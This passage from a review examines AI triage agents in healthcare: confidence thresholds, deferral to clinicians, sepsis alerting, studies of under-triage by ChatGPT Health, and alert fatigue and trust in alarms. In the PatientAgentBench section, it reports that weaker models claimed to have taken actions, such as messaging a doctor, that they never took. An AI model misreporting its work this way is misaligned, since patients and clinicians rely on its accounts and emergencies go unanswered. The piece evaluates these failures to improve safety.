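Rajesh and colleagues used a version of this idea in a system that keeps five sets of instructions from different stages of its learning. With each set, the model proposes three drug regimens for a visit. The system counts these proposals as votes, giving more weight to first choices and to the instructions that worked best on a separate group of patients. The winning regimen's share of the vote is the confidence score. A clinic can then let the system handle the visits with the highest scores and send the rest to a specialist. The share of visits that the system handles is its coverage.

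The table shows the trade-off for 100 visits, based on results from a second group of Ugandan patients whose records the system had not learned from.

| Coverage | Agreement with the physician on these visits | Disagreements that no specialist sees | Visits for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 75% | 25 | 0 |
| Most confident half | 95% | 2.5 | 50 |
| Most confident quarter | 99% | 0.25 | 75 |

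Cutting coverage from all visits to half adds 50 specialist reviews and catches 22.5 disagreements, or roughly one for every two reviews. Cutting it again to a quarter adds 25 more reviews and catches 2.25 more disagreements, or one for every 11 reviews. A clinic that considers an unseen disagreement less than 11 times as bad as a needless review should therefore prefer half coverage to a quarter.

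These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs in hindsight. The same confidence score also corresponds to different rates of agreement with physicians in different clinics. Where confidence was at least 0.85, the system agreed with the physician on 92% of visits in this group but only 86% in the other. Physicians prescribe partly according to what is in stock and what families can afford, so agreement with them does not prove that a regimen was the best one. The researchers say the system is not validated for prescribing by itself.

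Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time it is run on a case catches errors that appear in only some runs, but misses those that appear in every run. Errors caused by a gap in the model's training are likely to be missed for this reason.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer also accounts for whether a clinician would do better than the AI. Developers train a second model, often called a rejector, on past cases with the AI's answer, a clinician's answer and the correct answer. The rejector learns to send each new case to the AI or a clinician, whichever is more likely to be right.

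*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a rejector on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The rejector could accept the AI's answer, send the case to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist along with the AI's answer. Accuracy was 92.0% for the AI alone, 91.9% for radiologists alone and 92.3% for radiologists with AI help. When the rejector allocated the cases, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists had to read only 38.2% of them. The gain was possible because the AI and the radiologists had different strengths. With only the usual two options, the AI or an unaided radiologist, the rejector did no better than the AI alone.

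A version of the rejector that received only the name of the finding (such as a fracture or an enlarged heart), without the X-ray, also reached 97.5%. It had learned which findings to leave to the AI and which to pass to a radiologist. This catches categories of cases that the AI handles badly, but it can't pick out an unusual fracture that the AI will misread. Sun and colleagues also combined the radiologists' readings into a single average reader, who may be better or worse than the radiologist on duty. Few hospitals could train such a rejector today, because they would need clinicians' independent answers on the same cases, and the researchers found only one suitable public dataset.

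### Fetching more context before calling

Sometimes the patient's notes already contain the fact that would settle an ambiguous case. COMPOSER-LLM adds a language model to COMPOSER to search the notes in such cases before alerting a nurse (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). Every hour, the original model calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient in the emergency department. If the score is above 0.75, the system alerts the nurse straight away, and if it is below 0.5, it does nothing. For scores in between, the language model reads all the notes since admission and extracts signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A calculator then ranks the possible diagnoses, and the system alerts the nurse only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

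On past patients, this raised the positive predictive value (PPV) from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell only from 72.9% to 72.1%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to about four. When the researchers had the language model search only for signs of sepsis, the PPV reached just 31.9%, so much of the improvement came from considering other explanations for the patient's condition. Results were similar in six weeks of live use in two emergency departments. Some of the remaining false alarms were still useful. Two clinicians on the team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went out.

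More than a quarter of patients with sepsis still did not trigger an alert. The language model never reviews a patient whose score stays below 0.5, even if a nurse has written "looks septic" in the notes. Having the model judge every patient from the notes alone would not fix this, because its sensitivity was only 34.4% when the researchers tested that approach.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

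The most widely reported evidence on missed escalations comes from ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise the public. It does not call clinicians. When it "escalates", it tells patients to seek care, which they must then arrange themselves.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as test results, and entered each of the 60 resulting vignettes in 16 variants. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting to care. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each vignette on a scale from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency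 department now). Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and half had two acceptable levels.

Of the 960 responses, 64 were to vignettes for which only D was correct. ChatGPT Health chose C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, in 33 of these (52%). In the vignettes for which only A was correct, it recommended more care than necessary 65% of the time, usually a routine appointment. Reassurance from friends or family made no significant difference in the clear cases but shifted its advice in borderline ones.

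The 52% comes from 64 responses about just two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so it does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the product recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. The test is better evidence that the product can fail on emergencies that are still developing. For the asthma patient, its answers mentioned rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

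The variants also suggest which errors a check for agreement across runs would have caught, although they differed in details such as race and so were not exact repeats. Suppose the software asked for human help unless at least 14 of the 16 answers matched. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, it chose C five times for the ketoacidosis patient with test results and 13 times for the asthma patient with test results, so both cases would have reached a human. But it chose C 15 times for the asthma patient with symptoms alone, so that error would not have reached one. Ward rules on breathing and oxygen would have missed the ketoacidosis patient, who took 20 breaths a minute and had an oxygen saturation of 98%. A rule about blood ketones would have caught that case if the patient had the result.

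An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study's format, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Medical Economics reports that the company also argued it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In their prompt, the researchers told the model to answer with a single letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

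A later retest partly supports OpenAI. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 vignettes, without the variants, through six leading models, but not ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models rated the emergencies too low in 17% of responses. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's ordinary language and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter. All the free-text answers scored as too low advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as C. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home ketone test came back high. The physician who audited the answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go there immediately,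 so part of the original 52% may reflect a dispute about asthma care.

Still, free text made the measured result worse, contrary to what OpenAI's objection would suggest. Advice that depends on a home test also protects only patients who have the test and use it. Neither study let the patient reply, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment.

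*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested a newer OpenAI model, ChatGPT-5.5, on respiratory questions. The model rated seven of 150 cases too low and eight too high. Four of the seven were among the 50 high-risk cases, a much lower miss rate than 52%, but the two tests used different cases, so the figures do not measure how much the product has improved.

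### Concern that builds over hours

Asthma and ketoacidosis can get worse over hours, and an agent that judges each moment separately can't tell a patient who is deteriorating from one who is stable at the same level. Subaharan and colleagues studied this with simulated ward patients. They turned each hour's readings into a score from 0 to 1 and escalated at 0.6. In their formula, low blood pressure and low oxygen together give 0.52, and adding fast breathing gives 0.68. A patient who has been at 0.52 for eight hours therefore has the same score as one who has just reached it, and the escalation seems sudden when the breathing rate goes up.

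They compared this score with two others that take earlier readings into account. The first uses simple smoothing, adding 30% of the new score to 70% of the previous smoothed score. It can rise dangerously slowly. If all three signs turned abnormal in the same hour in a previously normal patient, the smoothed score would take another six hours to reach 0.6. The second adds momentum, so a score that is already rising goes up faster. In the same case, it would cross 0.6 at the next hourly reading.

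The largest hourly jump in the score averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.22 with momentum and 0.13 with smoothing. The time from the first raised score to the escalation averaged 2.5 hours without memory and 2.3 hours with momentum, so memory did not give staff more warning. Memory might still help by producing a curve that shows a nurse how long concern has been building, but no nurse used one in this study. The language model only wrote notes to match the chosen action and did not judge risk. The score starts from fixed cut-offs, so a fall in mean arterial pressure from 95 to 76 during a shift adds nothing to it.

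### Monitors and agents that skip the questions

A separate monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads the agent's conversation and calls a clinician if something in it looks dangerous. Because it does not rely on the agent's confidence, it can catch some errors the agent is confident about. In the psychiatric emergencies that chatbots rated too low, the chatbots often described severe deterioration in their explanations but chose a lower level because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. A monitor could have flagged those descriptions, although one built on a similar model might have accepted the same reasoning.

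ChatGPT Health has a safeguard, similar to a monitor, that displays a banner offering a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 vignettes of patients with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. In one vignette, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants of that vignette without test results and in none of the 16 with normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The researchers could not see what controls the banner, but they showed that irrelevant text can stop it from appearing.

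Agents that carry out tasks can also miss an emergency because they never ask about it. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios. Each model acted as an agent that talked with a simulated patient for up to 15 turns and could use 15 tools, for instance to book appointments, request refills or message a doctor. The agent was not told the patient's symptoms and concerns and had to ask about them. A panel of language models scored each conversation on six dimensions, including triage quality and clinical safety.

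Pass rates varied most on triage quality, from 32% for the weakest model to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without checking whether the patient was ill. An agent that books the appointment correctly without asking about symptoms may have no reason for doubt, so neither a confidence cut-off nor repeated runs would help, but requiring a few screening questions before any booking might. The weakest models also reported actions that they had not carried out. If the action is a message to a doctor, the patient will wait for a call that the doctor doesn't know to make. The strongest models failed in only 1% to 3% of cases on clinical safety and on the accuracy of their actions, but those failures included leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

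The scoring panel provides some evidence about monitors. Its scores were close to those of licensed clinicians for 79% to 93% of ratings, about as close as clinicians' scores were to each other's. It also had a record of the agent's tool use, so it could detect a booking that never happened. But the panel scored conversations after they had ended and had the patient's full story. A live monitor would have only what the patient had said so far, and if the agent never asked about chest pain, the conversation might contain no sign of it.

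### Why a miss rate is not enough

A company could truthfully claim 0% under-triage for an agent that sends every patient to the emergency department. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 vignettes required immediate emergency care, so this agent would still triage half of them correctly.

Real systems can miss few emergencies while escalating many other cases unnecessarily. The psychiatric chatbots missed only 5.5% of emergencies, but in the other cases they recommended more urgent care than necessary about 61% of the time. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes one study with 2% under-triage and 27% over-triage, and another with 11% and 8%. The studies defined and counted errors differently, so the figures do not show which tool was better, but anyone who saw only the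 miss rates would choose the first without knowing how many people it sent to hospital needlessly. A third study reported 17% under-triage and 29% over-triage, so frequent needless escalation does not guarantee a low miss rate.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags or referrals to care less often than older models and physicians did, according to the physicians who compared their answers. The announcement gives no rate of needless referrals, so it is unclear whether the model has become better at recognising emergencies or simply tells more people to see a doctor.

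## What alert volume does to clinicians' attention

Needless escalations take up staff time and may make clinicians less likely to act on warranted ones. Alert burden is the number of alerts a clinician receives, together with the time they take and the interruptions they cause. Alert fatigue is a drop in responsiveness caused by too many alerts, or too many uninformative ones. A nurse who gets 60 alerts in a shift and gives the last as much thought as the first has a high alert burden but no alert fatigue.

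A hospital can measure alert burden from its computer logs. To show alert fatigue, it needs evidence that clinicians used to respond better, that they now fail to respond when they should, and that the alerts caused the change. Most research on alert burden and alert fatigue is about bedside alarms, prescribing alerts and reminders in electronic records, not AI agents.

### Measuring burden and fatigue

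In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched systematic reviews for researchers' definitions of alert fatigue, expecting to find standard ones. Only one of the 22 reviews they found had a working definition, and it used the number of alerts, which measures burden, as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve reported alert counts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

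| Measure | What it records | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per clinician, order or visit | Burden | Whether anyone's behaviour has changed |
| Override rate | How often clinicians dismiss alerts | Whether they were right to |
| Response time | How long an alert waits | Whether the clinician was busy, or had good reason to think it could wait |
| Self-report | How clinicians feel about alerts | What they do when one appears |

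Computer logs can also undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. According to the logs, doctors had not overridden 182 of them. But the patients' records showed that doctors had often placed the same order again within 48 hours, and at least 155 of the 182 turned out to be overrides.

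Self-reports have a different weakness because they cannot show whether unread alerts mattered. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 81% of surveyed physicians said the number of alerts overwhelmed them and 55% admitted dismissing alerts unread. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* denied having any fatigue because "we don't rely on those alerts". A fatigue survey would count this doctor as unaffected, even though the alerts are no longer of any use.

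Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences. Under this definition, a clinician who correctly dismisses a useless alert has responded appropriately, and one who never found the alerts useful does not count as newly fatigued. Ray and colleagues present the measure as a hypothesis that needs testing. It would take a lot of work to apply, because somebody has to judge responses case by case, and the reviewers in Seoul often disagreed about which responses were appropriate. It would also miss fatigue that set in before the baseline, so a hospital that adds an AI agent to a ward where nurses already ignore most alerts might see no decline.

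### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms for alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians have too much to process and cannot pick out the relevant alerts in time. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians get used to a repeated alert and respond to it less, even when they have plenty of time. Overload calls for fewer and more informative alerts, or a lighter workload. If the problem is desensitisation, it might be enough to retire old alerts or change how they look.

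*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

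Acceptance depended on how many reminders came with each visit, not on how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. By that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. The number accepted per 100 visits would also fall, from 60 to 56 and then 49.

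About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient within the year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

To test whether clinicians become desensitised to alerts, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six newly introduced reminders. Only acceptance of the flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then declined, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers found no evidence of desensitisation, but six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year may have lost much of their responsiveness before the new ones arrived. But in an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

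The evidence for overload is also incomplete. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is not what we would expect if they were overloaded. Ancker and colleagues had to assume that repeated reminders were uninformative, because there were more than a million alerts, too many to read. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. That could be habit, but clinicians who had a good reason to decline a test may still have had that reason months later.

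*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), a study at UCLA Health, found that alerts can affect responses for longer than a single visit. The study examined an alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The alert did not interrupt the physician and offered buttons for recording a diagnosis or a plan. The data covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The table shows how often physicians used the alert, adjusted for differences between physicians and between patients.

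| Alerts of any kind (except medication alerts) seen in the previous 90 days | Visits in which the physician used the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

The number of other alerts in the same visit mattered less. Physicians used the depression alert in 35% of visits when it appeared alone and in 30% when it appeared with three or more others.

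In June 2019, the average number of alerts competing with the depression alert doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit. Physicians had been using the depression alert in 50% to 60% of visits, but that share then fell gradually over many months. A hospital that checks responses only in the first few weeks after adding alerts could easily miss such a decline.

These results are hard to explain by the effort of the current visit alone, so they give some support to the idea that physicians become desensitised, though to alerts in general rather than to one familiar message. The pattern held when Murad and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between physicians, so it does not arise just because less responsive physicians receive more alerts. But they did not adjust for the date. Alert counts rose over the same period in which responses fell, and something else that changed in those years may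 explain part of the decline. The decline began before a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown, so neither started it.

Evidence on whether frequent bedside alarms slow nurses' responses is mixed. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. On the general ward, 99% of alarms about a patient's condition required no action. Nurses took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm if the patient's monitor had sounded fewer than 30 alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes if it had sounded 80 or more. The sample was too small to adjust for workload. A later study at the same hospital found no link between response time and the number of alarms in the previous two hours, although nurses did respond more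 slowly as their shifts went on. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, in a summary of the later study, reports an average response time of seven minutes overall but under one minute for alarms that needed action. Nurses may therefore have been slow mainly when they had reason to think an alarm could wait.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

In the UCLA study, psychiatrists used the depression alert in 8% of visits, compared with 35% for internal medicine specialists. Fatigue probably doesn't explain most of that gap, since psychiatrists have little need for a reminder to consider depression.

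Prescribing alerts raise the same problem of interpretation. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled many studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. But the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of alert and found similarly wide ranges.

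| What the alert concerned | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The lower figure for kidney alerts, 12%, comes from one of the included studies, although the review's summary gives 27% as the low end of the range. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely about which overrides were appropriate, but each study used its own criteria, which probably explains some of the spread.

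A hospital that looks only at override rates may choose the wrong alerts to fix. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues included in their review, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of interaction alerts. The study's reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the interaction overrides. Out of 100 alerts of each kind, doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about six allergy alerts and 53 interaction alerts.

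Ray and colleagues argue that results like these are evidence against fatigue, because fatigued clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may have described it badly. If so, sending fewer interaction alerts would not solve the problem and could remove some that patients need. The argument is not conclusive, since a tired doctor might still read an allergy alert, but it is a good reason for a hospital to find out why doctors override alerts before deleting any.

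Doctors in the Seoul emergency department overrode 355 of 382 alerts (93%), and reviewers considered 340 of those overrides justified. Only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, so doctors should have overridden nearly all of them. Doctors responded appropriately to 92% of the alerts overall, but they followed only 13 of the 28 relevant ones and wrongly overrode the other 15. Park and colleagues deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so these rates do not describe the whole department. Without a baseline, it is also unclear whether doctors missed the 15 because of fatigue, unclear wording or lost trust in a system that was usually wrong.

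### The cost of interruptions and what reduction programmes achieved

An alert takes time even when the clinician is right to dismiss it. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* describes a programme at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, where nurses saw about 88,700 interruptive alerts (ones the user must acknowledge before continuing work) a month. At an assumed eight seconds each, the alerts took up 197 hours a month across all the nurses. That estimate leaves out the time a nurse needs to get back into the interrupted task and any mistakes caused by losing track of it. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other settings in which frequent false alarms divided people's attention and made them worse at the tasks they were doing.

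*A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* describes a programme led by a nurse specialising in information systems, with support from a physician and a human factors engineer. The team picked alerts that appeared very often, shortened their text, moved them to more useful moments and tested the new versions with nurses on the wards. Interruptive alerts fell by 42% between the first and second halves of 2022, and by the first half of 2023 they were down 58%. The work took about 74 hours of staff time and was saving 83 hours a month by the end of 2022.

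In Atlanta, the share of alerts that nurses acted on doubled, from 7.9% to 16.0%. The number they acted on also rose, from about 42,000 to 49,000 in six months, so the share did not rise only because ignored alerts were removed. Removing alerts can improve such a rate without any change in behaviour. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and their hospital removes 500 that they always override, the override rate drops from 93% to 86%, though the pharmacists treat the remaining alerts exactly as before. The new wording and timing of the Atlanta alerts may have contributed as much as the lower volume, since the team changed them together.

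Small teams can greatly reduce the alert burden because a few alerts often cause much of it. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a team at the Mayo Clinic found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in its hospitals over six months. One of the 11 warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. It became much more frequent in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Bedside nurses received the alert but considered it a matter for infection-control staff, and the team recommended sending it only to those staff. About half of the interruptions at Mayo concerned regulations and compliance, so removing them may require agreement from people who never see the alerts on a ward.

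It is less clear that patients benefit. Of the 44 studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five looked at clinical outcomes. The hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests the removed alerts had been doing little good, but it isn't evidence that doctors paid more attention to the rest.

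### When more escalations help fewer patients

The following numbers are invented to show how alert volume could cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive system. An AI agent monitors a group of patients, and its operators are choosing between two alert thresholds.

| Invented example | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 100 | 200 |
| Warranted escalations | 20 | 26 |
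| Share of warranted escalations that clinicians answer | 90% | 60% |
| Patients rescued | 18 | 15.6 |

Lowering the threshold increases the number of patients found who need a clinician from 20 to 26, but clinicians rescue 2.4 fewer patients. The lower threshold would still score better in a test of the software alone, because that test would count only the patients found.

The result depends on the assumption that clinicians' response falls from 90% to 60% when the number of escalations doubles. The two thresholds would lead to equal numbers of rescues if response fell to 69%, a relative drop of 23%. Murad and colleagues found a similar drop, 25%, between physicians who had seen 125 to 333 alerts and those who had seen 334 to 720. But response was slightly higher at 125 to 333 alerts than below 125, so doubling a small number of alerts may do no harm. The figures from Ancker and colleagues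 suggest a steeper fall, but they come from comparing clinicians with one another, not from an experiment that changed the number of reminders.

Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which public health messages went out by email, fax or text. The odds that recipients remembered the content were 41% lower for each additional message per week. That figure is also an association, and remembering a bulletin is very different from going to see a patient.

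The example also assumes that clinicians become less responsive to both warranted and needless escalations. If they can tell the two apart, as the nurses in Philadelphia perhaps could, they might answer 60% of all 200 escalations but 90% of the warranted ones. They would then rescue 23.4 patients, and the lower threshold would be better.

It is plausible that clinicians pay less attention to AI escalations as the number of escalations rises, but there is little direct evidence for this. The closest evidence comes from wearable monitors for hospital patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on these devices, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. Some wards avoided alarms or turned them off because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses. An agent that reads the record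 and explains its concern might hold clinicians' attention better than a monitor does, but the Sentinel study cannot show whether it would, because nobody had to answer the agent's escalations. A hospital could test the effect of alert volume by trying both thresholds for several months each, in random order, and having reviewers check how many of the warranted escalations clinicians answered.

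## Trust: acting on warnings and relying on silence

Even a clinician with plenty of time for an escalation has to decide whether to take the system's warnings seriously, and whether it is safe to leave alone the patients it has not flagged. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much, and when it malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

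Trust in a system may also be justified for one function but not for another. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes BioButton, a chest sensor for heart rate, temperature and breathing that UC Davis Health in California tried out on a bone marrow transplant unit. Nurses there heard that it could help detect bleeding strokes early. Melissa Beebe, one of the nurses, objected that those three signs change late in such a stroke, and that the sensor did not measure earlier ones such as slurred speech. If she was right, nurses could trust the sensor to detect a fever but should not have been reassured about strokes when it gave no alert.

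### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the system by acting when the light comes on, and relies on it by doing nothing about ice while the light stays off.

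Compliance should depend on PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that did not need a clinician. Needless escalations therefore give clinicians a reason to comply less, and missed escalations a reason to rely less on silence. The table shows both predictive values, calculated from results in earlier sections. Its last column shows how often a silent case did need a clinician.

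| System | Escalations that were warranted | Silent cases that needed a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, study readings | 64% | 3.7% |
| Fixed rules, study readings | 41% | 0.9% |
| Sentinel, if only 2% of readings need action | 11% | 0.3% |
| eCART, cut-off of 94 | 19% | 0.9% |
| eCART, cut-off of 97 | 27% | 1.3% |

A nurse would have more reason to doubt a flag from the fixed rules than one from Sentinel, but also more reason to feel reassured about a patient the rules had not flagged. If the same Sentinel software were used on healthier patients, staff should trust its flags less and worry less about patients it did not flag.

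If the software ranks patients correctly by risk, moving the threshold changes PPV and NPV in opposite directions. Lowering it adds alerts for the highest-risk patients who were previously below it. These patients are less likely to need a clinician than those already above the threshold, so PPV falls, but more likely to need one than those still below it, so NPV rises. Raising the threshold does the reverse, as the two eCART rows show.

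Clinicians will probably notice that alerts are more often correct after a threshold is raised, but miss the increase in deteriorating patients who trigger no alert. After eCART's cut-off goes from 94 to 97, a nurse who answers ten alerts a week will find nearly three deteriorating patients among them instead of two. To notice the additional missed cases, she would have to follow hundreds of patients who had no alert. Staff may therefore comply with alerts more often, as the hospital hoped, while still relying on silence that has become less safe.

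A clinician with calibrated trust may act on an alert while believing it is probably false. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless call, the clinician should respond to any alert with more than a 5% chance of being right. The average alert in every row of the table exceeds that threshold, even in the row at 11%.

### False alarms can damage both

Meyer's distinction suggests that false alarms should not reduce reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers had told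 the students which kind of error to expect.

Students with the false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. This loss of compliance was expected. But they also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure. Misses did not reduce compliance in the same way, since students whose alarm missed failures still responded to it in 0.37 seconds.

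Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms can make the whole system seem unreliable. The evidence is modest, with about eight students in each group. A later set of experiments in Berlin, described below, found no such effect, though its design was not well suited to finding one. If the effect does occur in hospitals, it weakens the case for low thresholds. Designers set thresholds low partly so that staff can safely leave patients alone when there is no alert, but nurses annoyed by needless calls might check those patients anyway.

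### The cry-wolf effect

People become less likely to comply with alarms after false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none.

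Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If 75% are true, a nurse who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers 75% of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, a nurse who matched would miss three in four of the patients who needed her.

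*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the four Berlin experiments, which had 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms made sense under the experiment's rules, at least when fewer than half were true, because participants lost two points whether they answered a false alarm or ignored a true one. On a ward, ignoring a true alarm is usually much worse than answering a false one.

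It is hard to say how unreliable alarms must be before people stop responding promptly. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and others in which responses were mostly quick when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slow when 25% were. If clinicians behaved like Getty's participants, they would respond slowly to the updated Epic sepsis model, which has a PPV of 13% to 26%.

They may not, because clinicians can often check an alarm. In the second Berlin experiment, participants could compare an alarm with data from the plant, which took about eight seconds from their other task. In the groups where only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, nobody still ignored more than 90% of them. Most people checked nearly every alarm. This took time, and participants whose alarms were true half the time or less completed 19% fewer orders in the other task than similar groups in the first experiment.

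Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little. Adding a third task made more difference, and three of the 12 participants whose alarms were true 10% of the time went back to ignoring more than 90% of them. A hospital that gives nurses the data behind an alert but no time to look at it may therefore still get the cry-wolf effect.

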